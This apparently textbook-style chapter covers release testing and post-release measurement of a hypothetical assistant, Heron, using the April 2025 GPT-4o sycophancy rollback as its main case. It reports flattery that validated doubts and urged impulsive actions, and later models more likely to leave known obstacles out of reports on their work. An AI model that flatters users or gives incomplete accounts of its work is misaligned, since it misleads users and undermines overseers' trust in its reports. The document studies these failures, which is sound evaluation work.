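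| Conversations per version | Heron 7's success rate | 95% interval for the difference, in points | "No significant loss" | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 77.0% | −6.6 to +0.6 | Pass | Fail |
| 10,000 | 79.6% | −1.5 to +0.7 | Pass | Fail |
| 40,000 | 79.6% | −0.96 to +0.16 | Pass | Pass |
| 400,000 | 79.6% | −0.58 to −0.22 | Fail | Pass |

A candidate that may have lost more than six points passes the usual test with 1,000 conversations. With 400,000 conversations, the loss is almost certainly real but smaller than the largest loss the team agreed to accept. If the two versions are equally good, the team needs about 25,000 conversations with each for an 80% chance that Heron 7 passes.

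A one-point drop means 40,000 more failed conversations a week, so choosing Δ requires judging what the candidate's other gains are worth. The team should set Δ before anyone sees the results. Small permitted losses can add up over several releases, so the team should also compare the candidate with a fixed older version. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so such losses could accumulate quickly.

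### Shadow runs, staged rollout and rollback

In a shadow run, Heron 6 answers the user as usual while the program sends a copy of the message to Heron 7 and stores Heron 7's answer. Shadowing one percent of traffic would give about 200,000 Heron 7 answers a week. Unlike replay, a shadow run uses today's messages on the production servers, so it can reveal crashes, slow answers and higher costs, as well as a jump in refusals. Heron 7 must not use any tool that changes something during the run, because both models could then take the same action and, for example, send the tenant's landlord two letters. Neither method can show how people would react to Heron 7's answers.

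A staged rollout gives the candidate to a growing share of users, such as 1%, 10%, 50% and then everyone. The team decides in advance how long each stage lasts and what would end it. Suppose Heron 6 shows a fault in one conversation in a thousand. With 1% of users, Heron 7 would hold about 5,700 conversations a day, so the graders should find about six cases a day if the rate hasn't changed. If the team goes back to Heron 6 whenever a day has 12 or more cases, the
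 chance of a false alarm is 1.4% per day. If the fault had become three times as common, the team would have a 92% chance of detecting the increase on the first day. If it had only doubled, the chance would be about half, so there is good reason to stay at 1% for several days.

Rollback criteria should also specify who can order a rollback and which version to restore. Engineers have to keep that version and its system prompt ready to use.

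The first stage can take place inside the company. OpenAI says it put GPT-6 Astra through alignment tests that could block deployment, and a period of restricted use, before its staff could widely use the model as a coding agent.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is excessive agreement and flattery. OpenAI reports that, besides flattering users, the model in the April update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

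*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives the fullest outside account. OpenAI's engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, and the company A/B tested the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. In those tests, users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return each day.

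HH's training included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before a launch, OpenAI also relies on experienced model designers, who talk to the candidate at length and judge whether it seems helpful, respectful and faithful to the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks".

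The two accounts differ on what the testers found. OpenAI writes that some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but that they did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, partly because some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them this team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal testing. But the newspaper's version makes the decision harder to defend, because engineers can test for a named fault much more easily than for a vague sense that something is off.

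OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The company went ahead, and events moved quickly:

- **Thursday, April 24:** The rollout began.
- **Friday, April 25:** Every user had the new version, and complaints started right away. When someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".
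- **Sunday, April 27:** OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended and changed the system prompt late that night.
- **Monday, April 28:** A full rollback began. It took about 24 hours, because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

The rollout took only about a day, so most of the monitoring happened after everybody had the model. A slower rollout might not have been enough, because a small group had already used HH in the A/B test and liked it. Somebody would still have had to read the conversations and recognise the flattery.

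The rollback restored GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. A non-inferiority test of HH against GG would have treated GG's level of flattery as acceptable.

### The argument for releasing it

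OpenAI launched HH because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The argument for launching was stronger than it looks in hindsight:

1. The tests that the team tracks show no loss.
2. Users prefer the new version.
3. Users return to it more often.
4. What users choose is good for them.
5. An unquantified hunch should not outweigh data.

Therefore, the team should release the new version.

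The clean test results were no evidence about sycophancy, since none of the tests measured it. OpenAI's staff could have seen this gap in advance, because they had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. No test suite covers everything, and a team that waits for complete coverage will never release anything, but this is a fair defence only for faults that nobody has imagined.

Users' preference for HH was probably real, but the evidence for it was less independent of the training than it seemed. OpenAI trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of rating as one measure in its A/B tests. As Meta found with love reactions, training can raise such a measure without making answers more useful. Side-by-side choices and return visits are the best counter-evidence, because they also favoured HH and neither was the new reward. However, flattery could raise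 all three measures. If it did, choosing the candidate that scored best would tend to select the most flattering one.

A count of return visits doesn't show whether people come back because an assistant is useful or because it flatters them. OpenAI's spokesperson defends the measure on the ground that people return to something useful. In a study by OpenAI and MIT, however, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that use caused harm, because unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, but it weakens the case that more visits mean more benefit.

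The decision depends mainly on whether users' choices show what is good for them. Someone whose bad business plan is praised by the assistant can't tell from the praise that the plan is bad. But if users' choices don't count, the company decides what is good for hundreds of millions of people, most of whom know their own lives better than it does. That is a strong reason to let users choose a warm or a formal tone. It is a much weaker reason to defer to their choices when the answer misleads them, because a choice based on false praise doesn't show what they would choose if they knew it was false.

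The testers' hunch was compatible with the data, because the A/B test measured whether users liked HH and the testers were worried about how it treated them. OpenAI later concluded that the testers had noticed a blind spot in its metrics. Still, giving them a veto would let a few experts impose their taste on everyone. The April case is also famous because the hunch was right, and OpenAI didn't report in its account how often testers object to versions that turn out fine.

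We can roughly estimate how much weight a tester's objection deserves. Suppose one in ten candidates that pass every gate has a serious hidden fault, and testers object to 80% of the faulty candidates and 20% of the good ones. An objection then raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 31%. That chance is probably too low to justify blocking the candidate permanently, but it easily justifies delaying release by a week.

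Heron's team could use the week to test the hunch. Eight testers could use both versions without knowing which is which, then each say which one flatters more. If the versions were equally flattering, all eight would pick the same one less than 1% of the time. Engineers could also ask each version to assess 500 weak business plans, presenting each plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If Heron 7 is much kinder to the user's own plans and Heron 6 isn't, the team has found the fault and can keep the test as a check that later versions must pass.

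### Complaints about the less flattering GPT-5

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, before live use, the default model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, 64% below GPT-4o's 0.145, on fixed conversations that resembled real traffic and could provoke flattery. In early A/B tests during live use, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

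The offline test therefore predicted the direction and rough size of the live change, which is encouraging. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If similar graders produced all these figures, those graders could all miss the same subtle kinds of flattery.

Some users told OpenAI that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, points out that OpenAI had also removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu, so people could not switch back. OpenAI soon made GPT-5 warmer, adding phrases such as "Good question", and reported that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*.

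Pressure to please users continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

These complaints support the worry about experts' taste, but they don't show that people missed being misled, because an assistant can be warm and still say that a plan is bad. People also complain when a familiar model disappears. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that users mourned GPT-5.6 in November 2026 and called its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. So Heron's team should compare complaints about Heron 7 with those that followed earlier releases, not with those from a normal week.

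### OpenAI's promises and its later releases

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, and promised more user testing before release and a choice of default personalities. In a later, longer account on May 2, it also committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour, even when A/B results look good.

The promises about communication are the easiest to check. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Its *Model Release Notes* now include small adjustments, such as a January 2026 change to GPT-5.2's personality through its system prompt. OpenAI also announced a more measured tone for GPT-5.2 Instant that February. An October 2026 update to two existing models has its own system card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). OpenAI can still publish test results late. An update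 that changed how ChatGPT responds to distress went live on October 3, 2025, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) appeared 24 days later.

OpenAI also delivered the choice of personalities. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) lists "Friendly", "Candid" and "Quirky" among the options that came with GPT-5.1. These options reduce the conflict over taste, but the company then has to test each personality for sycophancy.

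OpenAI's published tests now cover more of the relevant risks. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a set of tests on emotional reliance. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used simulated users in long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and graded all of the model's replies instead of only the last.

GPT-5's system card has a section on sycophancy, but OpenAI's chapters on safety, health and hallucinations for GPT-6 Astra and the October 2026 update do not. OpenAI may still run the test internally, and tests of emotional reliance probably catch some of the same behaviour, but outsiders can't use these chapters to check whether flattery has returned. Results in system cards also come from offline tests unless OpenAI notes otherwise, so live figures like those for GPT-5 are especially valuable.

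The evidence for the promised "alpha" phase is weaker. OpenAI had described an optional trial for users who wanted to give feedback. Its later releases show early access for selected groups:

- Nearly 200 partners gave feedback on GPT-5.5, as OpenAI reports.
- GPT-5.6 went first to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).
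- A limited set of organisations received GPT-6 Astra a few days before paying users, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) describes.

Such partners can find faults in professional work, but they probably don't resemble the people who ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

The commitment to block launches is the most important and the hardest to verify. OpenAI introduced blocking alignment tests with GPT-6 Astra, but mainly because of the model's hacking ability, and the tests controlled use inside the company. In November 2026 it released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol even though both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists this among the highlights of OpenAI's system card. It is close to deception, one of the faults that OpenAI had promised would block a launch.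 Either OpenAI did not make this measure a condition of release, or it set a threshold that allowed the worse result.

In the same release, GPT-6.2 Astra set new highs on professional and scientific benchmarks, but early testers reported unproductive loops, abandoned tasks and confusing summaries, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, found it very unstable and odd, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (凤凰网, 2026). Other early testers praised it for spotting problems that rival models missed.

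An OpenAI employee replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days before launch, and that some reviewers had probably missed them. The complaints may have been partly out of date, but late changes can also make a company's own test results out of date. Heron's team should freeze the candidate before the final tests and repeat the release-blocking tests after any later change.

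### Gates at other companies

Microsoft's treatment of Copilot guardrails comes closest to a non-inferiority rule, since Microsoft delays a release until the test can rule out a serious loss. Dropbox blocks a release for missing citations but only tracks tone. Meta judges new versions of its characters mainly by live engagement. HH would probably have done well on engagement, so a gate based on it might not have stopped HH.

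In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic's system cards contain a lot that OpenAI's leave out. Anthropic has reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. Readers can use those figures to compare models, but can't tell from them what score would have stopped a release.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed faults that got worse in models they released. Anthropic's model became weaker at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. GPT-5's default model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on difficult tests of threatening hate and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers judged the sexual content to be of low severity, and the company planned improvements after release. Either decision to release may have been reasonable, but to judge them, an outsider would need to know how large a decline each company had decided to accept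 before it saw the results.

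## Satisfaction, engagement and benefit

Once every user has Heron 7, its makers want to know how satisfied people are with it. Researchers tackled a similar problem in the 1990s, when computers began to give train times and other information over the telephone. In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed predicting users' satisfaction from whether the conversation achieved its task and how much trouble it took.

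### The PARADISE formula

performance = α × N(κ) − (w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …)

κ is a kappa statistic, like the one for checking model judges, and measures how often the system and the user ended up with the right facts, such as the right departure city. Each c measures something that should be kept low, such as the number of messages used to clear up misunderstandings. N converts each measure into standard deviations above or below its average, which puts all the measures on one scale. Researchers ask users how satisfied they were, then use regression to find the weights α and w that best predict their answers.

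Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 users of two train timetable systems. System A asked a separate question to confirm each fact, while System B stated its interpretation and continued the dialogue.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction (ratings from 1 to 6) | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Task success (κ) | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Messages spent on repairs | 27 | 10 |

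The regression gave a weight of 0.40 to task success and 0.78 to repairs. System A was 0.24 standard deviations above average on task success and 0.69 above average on repairs, so its performance was 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69, or −0.44. System B scored +0.44. System A completed more tasks but scored lower because its users had to go through more repairs.

Walker and colleagues warned against applying weights learned on one system to new systems or tasks without further tests. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that such weights predicted satisfaction much better on some systems than on others, and that the method could not distinguish between groups of users.

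Heron's team would find this formula harder to use, because most requests to Heron have no list of correct facts to compare with. The formula also treats satisfaction as the goal. If travellers never noticed when a system gave them the wrong departure time, the regression would give task success a weight near zero, and wrong times would barely lower the score.

### Three outcomes and four hard cases

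Engagement is how much people use the assistant: whether they return, continue a conversation or send more messages. Satisfaction is how well users judge that the assistant served them, whether they say so or the team infers it from what they do. Benefit is whether a user is in fact better off. The three usually go together, but four Heron users show how they can separate:

- Ana asks how many grams of flour are in a cup, gets the right answer and leaves.
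- Ben comes back the next morning because Heron's spreadsheet formula produced an error.
- Carla shows Heron a weak business plan. Heron calls it brilliant, and she happily spends the evening discussing it.
- Dev wants reassurance about taking two medicines together. Heron correctly warns him that the combination is dangerous, and he closes the app in annoyance.

| User | Engagement | Satisfaction | Benefit |
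|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, one perfect answer | Low | High | Yes |
| Ben, a failed answer | High | Low | No, and he lost time |
| Carla, false praise | High | High | No, and she may lose money |
| Dev, a correct warning | Low | Low | Yes, if he heeds it |

Engagement is misleading in all four cases, and satisfaction is misleading for Carla and Dev. The cases are deliberately awkward, so they don't show that either measure is usually wrong.

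Some developers treat engagement as a sign of satisfaction. Nie and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a user of Meta's characters would continue the conversation within ten minutes, reasoning that people continue when the content is engaging and satisfactory. The classifier was one of only two predictors of user behaviour they kept for selecting training examples. Using engagement this way makes sense for a character whose purpose is conversation, but on Heron the same classifier would count Ana's answer as a failure.

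Dev's case also occurs in practice. The classifier that Han and colleagues trained on love reactions sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart when the assistant refuses a request. Filtering such examples out of the training data with a simple safety classifier hardly helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

Satisfaction can also change as people learn more. Dev may be grateful once a pharmacist confirms the warning, and Carla may be angry once the business fails. Heron's team could therefore ask a random sample of users a week later whether the advice worked. This would measure benefit more closely, but it would miss people who never discover that an answer was wrong. Somebody has to check the answer itself to catch those cases.

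### The bias in thumbs-up ratings

The simplest measure of satisfaction is explicit feedback, such as a thumb up or down. Few users give it, and those who do are not a random sample. Suppose Heron gives a million answers and 95% of them satisfy the user. Users click thumbs-up on 0.5% of the satisfying answers and thumbs-down on 3% of the unsatisfying ones.

| Answers | Number | Share of users who click | Clicks |
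|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying | 950,000 | 0.5% | 4,750 |
| Unsatisfying | 50,000 | 3% | 1,500 |

The thumbs-up share is 4,750 out of 6,250, or 76%, far below the true figure of 95%. Collecting more clicks doesn't correct this, because the share measures the wrong quantity. The estimate is already precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 75% to 77%.

The size of the bias depends on the ratio of the two click rates:

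odds of thumbs-up = odds of satisfaction × (click rate when satisfied/click rate when dissatisfied)

In the example, the odds of satisfaction are 95 to 5, or 19, and 19 × 0.5/3 is about 3.2, which corresponds to 76%.

If satisfied users start clicking twice as often, the thumbs-up share rises to 9,500 out of 11,000, or 86%, with no change in quality. Heron 7's warmer tone could easily have this effect. But if satisfaction fell to 90.5% while satisfied users doubled their clicking, the thumbs-up share would stay at 76%, even though unsatisfying answers had nearly doubled. An A/B test removes the bias only if both versions leave people equally inclined to click.

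Han and colleagues found that love reactions are more common in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bond with the assistant. A version that has more of these conversations will get more love reactions even if its answers are no better.

A survey of randomly chosen users reduces the bias, because more people respond when asked directly. If 20% of satisfied users and 30% of dissatisfied ones answer, the survey will show 93% satisfaction, much closer to the true 95%. A survey can still miss users who never see the invitation. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) received 4,076 responses from users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, whom they invited through a pop-up on the website. The mode was at first available only on mobile devices, and users who never opened the website could not reply.

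### Satisfaction inferred from conversations

Many users who never click thumbs-up or thumbs-down still reveal what they think of an answer in their next message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from Chatbot Arena. The second user message contained feedback in 30 of 34 conversations from WildChat and 43 of 74 from Chatbot Arena. Most of the feedback was negative, and praise was rare.

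Their categories include praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting it, and asking for missing information. Abandonment, when the user simply stops, is another common sign. Every one of them has an innocent or misleading explanation:

| What the user does | Usual interpretation | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrases the question | The answer missed the point | The answer helped the user see what to ask |
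| Corrects the assistant | The answer was wrong | The user is wrong, and the assistant was right |
| Asks for more detail | The answer was incomplete | The answer made the user curious |
| Says thanks | The user is satisfied | The user is polite, or is thanking the assistant for something harmful |
| Stops writing | The user gave up | The user has what they came for |

Training an assistant on user praise could teach it to comply with harmful requests. Liu and colleagues compared samples of 1,000 messages and found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read the conversations, they found that users tended to praise the model for answering inappropriate requests instead of refusing. In the Chatbot Arena data, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get around the model's safety rules.

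Requests for more detail are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues count a request for missing information as negative, but Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* that follow-up questions can signal satisfaction, because a good answer may make the user curious. Since either can be true, a program has to use the context of the conversation and can't just count questions.

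Lin and colleagues work mostly at Microsoft, and their method, SPUR, has a language model learn the signs of satisfaction from past ratings:

1. GPT-4 reads conversations that users marked with a thumb up or down, and gives up to three reasons for each rating.
2. It condenses these reasons into two rubrics, one with ten signs of satisfaction and one with ten signs of dissatisfaction.
3. For each new conversation, it decides which signs are present and scores each from 1 to 10 for its likely effect on the user.
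4. The program adds up the scores for satisfaction and subtracts those for dissatisfaction.

Suppose a Heron user rephrases a question twice, corrects a date and finally says thanks. If the model gives the rephrasing 7, the correction 5 and the thanks 6, the total is 6 − (7 + 5) = −6, which suggests dissatisfaction despite the polite ending. The team can also use the separate scores to see what went wrong.

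The method can find complaints that a team would miss if it counted only thumbs. Microsoft trained small classifiers to detect two of the signs, gratitude and negative feedback, and ran them for a week on conversations with Bing Copilot, its general assistant. Users gave more of their positive feedback through thumbs and more of their negative feedback in words.

*Speaking the Right Language* (2025) measures satisfaction with SPUR and engagement by the number of words the user types. Measuring the two separately is sensible, because someone who has to explain a request three times will also type a lot of words.

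### How accurate the inferences are

Detecting feedback is hard even for people. When two researchers working with Liu labelled the same conversations, their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on what kind it was. GPT-4o-mini did much worse, finding only 36% of the messages with feedback in complete conversations. Of the messages it flagged, 61% contained feedback. For every 100 messages with feedback, it would flag about 59 messages, 23 of them wrongly. Newer models probably do better, but a team should measure these rates before it relies on a model's counts.

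SPUR looks more accurate. Lin and colleagues report a weighted F1 of 75.4% at predicting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on Bing Copilot, after learning from about 400 rated conversations. GPT-4 without the rubrics reached 68.3%, and a general-purpose reward model reached 52.7%. But a simple regression on numerical summaries of the text reached 73.3%, so SPUR's main advantage over that method is that people can read the reasons for its predictions.

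SPUR learns from and is tested against thumbs ratings from the small group of users who give them, so it may be less accurate for everyone else. Its rubrics also transfer poorly between products. Lin and colleagues applied the Bing Copilot rubrics to three other sets of conversations, about bookings, other practical tasks and film recommendations. Learning new rubrics for each set improved F1 by an average of 13% over the Bing Copilot rubrics.

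SPUR did less well in later tests. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) used the same three sets but added a category for users who were neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. SPUR was not built to recognise such users, and its scores ranged from 32% to 67% across the measures. Many real conversations probably belong in that category.

The most demanding test compares the estimates with users' own ratings of each answer. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes such ratings for 6,474 answers. They come from conversations in Chinese in which 90 users, mostly students, planned trips, meals, gifts and courses of study.

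| Estimator | Correlation with users' ratings |
|---|---|
| Rubrics in the style of SPUR | 0.13 |
| Best judge that knew nothing about the user | 0.21 |
| The same user's rating of a similar earlier answer | 0.33 |
| Judge with a summary of the user's past ratings | 0.36 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to SPUR. All the judges used Qwen3-8B, a small model, whereas Lin and colleagues chose GPT-4 because smaller models struggled to score the rubrics. SPUR also only sorts conversations into satisfied and dissatisfied, which limits its correlation with a five-point scale. A stronger judge, GPT-5.4-mini, reached 0.42 when given the summaries of past ratings, but on only 20 users.

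Reusing an old rating works almost as well as the best judge in the table, even though it ignores the quality of the new answer. Much of the 0.36 therefore probably comes from knowing which users give generous ratings, which can't help Heron's team compare two versions. Wang and colleagues recommend their evaluator only for screening models before a study with real users.

Averages over many conversations can still be informative if the estimator's errors are the same for both versions. They may differ for Heron 7, because people tend to answer a warm assistant warmly, and the estimator may count their politeness as satisfaction. The team can measure this bias by comparing the estimates with the results of a small random survey for each version, much as it would use human labels to correct a model judge.

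### The OpenAI and MIT study

Ratings and conversations can't show whether people are better off. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, and 981 finished.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use with harmful consequences).

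People randomly assigned to the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. After adjustment for time spent, both voice groups were slightly less lonely and slightly less dependent than the text group. The differences were 0.03 to 0.04 points for loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4, and 0.07 to 0.11 points for dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics.

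These comparisons are weaker evidence than ordinary randomised results. The type of voice changed how long people used ChatGPT, so adjusting for time leaves out any harm the voice caused by keeping them there longer. The adjustment can also make the groups less comparable, because a person who talks to a dull voice for ten minutes may differ from one who talks to an engaging voice for ten minutes. People assigned to a voice could still type. If one type of chatbot led more people to quit the study, comparing those who stayed would also be biased.

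**Correlations with heavy use.** People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the study, saw other people less, and showed more dependence and problematic use. The researchers adjusted for people's earlier scores, which makes it less likely that the correlations arose simply because lonely people used ChatGPT more. That explanation is still possible, since someone who lost a friend or a job in the second week might become lonelier and also use the chatbot more. The "initial" scores for dependence and problematic use came from the end of the first week, so they could already include some effect of the chatbot.

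Participants in this study used the assistant for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged only 28. The results therefore provide little evidence about people who talk to an assistant for hours.

Across all groups in Fang and colleagues' study, people became slightly less lonely but also saw others slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. It can compare kinds of chatbot, but it can't show whether using ChatGPT is better than not using it.

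Phang and colleagues followed ordinary use for longer, though without random assignment. Over three months, they ran automatic classifiers on the voice conversations of about 6,000 heavy users to look for emotional signs, such as seeking support or expressing affection. The typical user showed most of these signs in fewer than 1% of conversations, while a small number of users showed them in more than half. Most people's behaviour changed little, but one small group showed more of these signs over time and another showed fewer. The researchers could not tell whether the model or events in people's lives caused these changes.

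### Signs of crisis and attachment

A small percentage of ChatGPT's users can be a lot of people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations after it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The company found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, and of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that these are weekly figures and that 0.15% of users also showed signs of planning or intending suicide. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people and 0.15% was about 1.2 million.

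These figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms occur in every society, so some will appear in any large collection of conversations. The Times reporters found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Those cases are evidence of serious harm, but not of how common it is. Mental health professionals told the reporters that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

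Detection errors matter a great deal at such low rates. Suppose 70 of 100,000 users are in crisis, and a classifier finds all of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It will flag about 170 people, about 100 of them by mistake. A classifier that misses half the real cases would instead make the count too low. The count also depends on where the company draws the line between, for example, affection and unhealthy attachment.

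Weekly figures also leave the yearly total uncertain. Assuming ChatGPT's users stayed the same all year, the share who showed signs of psychosis or mania at some point in the year would be 0.07% if the same people showed them every week, and about 3.6% (52 × 0.07%) if different people did each week.

At the same rates, 700 of Heron's users would show signs of psychosis or mania each week, and 1,500 would show signs of strong attachment. The team would need almost 290,000 users in each group of an A/B test to detect a rise in attachment from 0.15% to 0.18%. A test with 10% of users on each version could easily miss a change that affected 300 people a week after full release.

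### Whether return visits show usefulness

OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return each day, week or month, because that shows they find the product useful.

This argument has some merit, especially over long periods. Ana leaves quickly but will probably return the next time she bakes, while Ben will switch to a competitor if Heron keeps failing him. A monthly return rate could therefore get right the two cases that a count of messages gets wrong. It also doesn't depend on which users click a thumb or answer a survey.

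There is some evidence that satisfied people return. Han and colleagues found that among Meta AI users, a ten-percentage-point higher share of answers given a thumbs-up on the first day was associated with 5% higher odds of being active in the second week. A thumbs-down share ten points higher was associated with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, but one would expect them if people come back to an assistant that serves them well.

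Critics reply that people also return to things that harm them. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Her concern went back to 2020, when OpenAI's technology powered Replika, an app for creating artificial friends, and some users said they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) similarly warns that a later update, which made ChatGPT warmer, could be dangerous for isolated or vulnerable people.

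Measuring over longer periods doesn't solve this problem. Carla may return for months to an assistant that praises her plan, much as ChatGPT users came back more often to the flattering GPT-4o update, and Dev may leave for one that tells him what he wants to hear. A company that earns more when people return has little financial reason to look into either case.

How to interpret engagement also depends on the product's purpose. Nie and colleagues set out to increase engagement with Meta's characters, and people who return to an entertaining character may be getting what they want. But Fang and colleagues found that people who had used companion chatbots before the study showed more emotional dependence at the end of it. People use a general assistant like Heron both for help with spreadsheets and for company when they are lonely, so the same rise in return visits could mean different things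 for different users.

If Heron has 1,000 users, average daily use rises by one minute whether each of them spends one more minute with it or ten of them each spend 100 more. The first change is probably harmless, but the second deserves a closer look. Heron's team should therefore report use by the heaviest users separately. They should also check whether a rise in return visits comes with more correct answers or only with more praise.

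The dispute is partly about cause and effect, and an experiment could help settle it. Heron's team could invite heavy users to join a study and remind a random half of the participants to take regular breaks. A month later, it would ask all participants about their mood, sleep and contact with other people. If the reminders reduced use and the people who received them were clearly better off than the rest, return visits would be a poor sign of benefit for heavy users. Phang and colleagues believe that users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and choose whether to join. Asking for consent would make the sample less representative, but random assignment would still allow a fair comparison among those who agreed.

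## Distribution shift after release

Heron 7's ratings can fall between September and November even if nobody has changed the model. Its users may be asking for different things, or an answer that was correct in September may be wrong by November.

Let x be a request, together with the conversation before it, and let y be the answer that is right or that the user wants. P(x) is how often each request occurs, and P(y|x) is the chance that y is the right or wanted answer to x. A distribution shift is a change in either one. If q(x) is the chance that Heron's answer satisfies someone who sends request x, then

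average satisfaction = Σ P(x) × q(x)

A change in P(x) changes the weights in this sum. A change in P(y|x) changes q(x), even though Heron still gives the same answer. A change in Heron or in the software that runs it also changes q(x). A change in the grader affects only the measurement.

| What changed | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Before exams, students ask Heron to quiz them instead of explaining a topic | Compare samples of old and new requests |
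| Right or wanted answers | A new law gives landlords 14 days to return a deposit instead of 30, so Heron's usual answer is wrong | Have people label old requests again |
| The assistant | A new system prompt makes Heron answer the deposit question in one line, without the exceptions | Put the same requests to both versions |
| Serving software | A faulty server cuts the deposit letter off halfway | Send the same requests to a server known to work |
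| The grader | A new model judge fails every answer that names no source | Have the new judge score stored answers |

### The mix effect

Suppose people are satisfied with 90% of Heron's answers to factual questions and 60% of its answers to requests for personal advice. Factual questions fall from 80% of requests in September to 60% by November.

| | Factual | Personal advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
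| September, 80/20 mix | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| November, 60/40 mix, same quality | 90% | 60% | 78% |
| November, 60/40 mix, both one point better | 91% | 61% | 79% |

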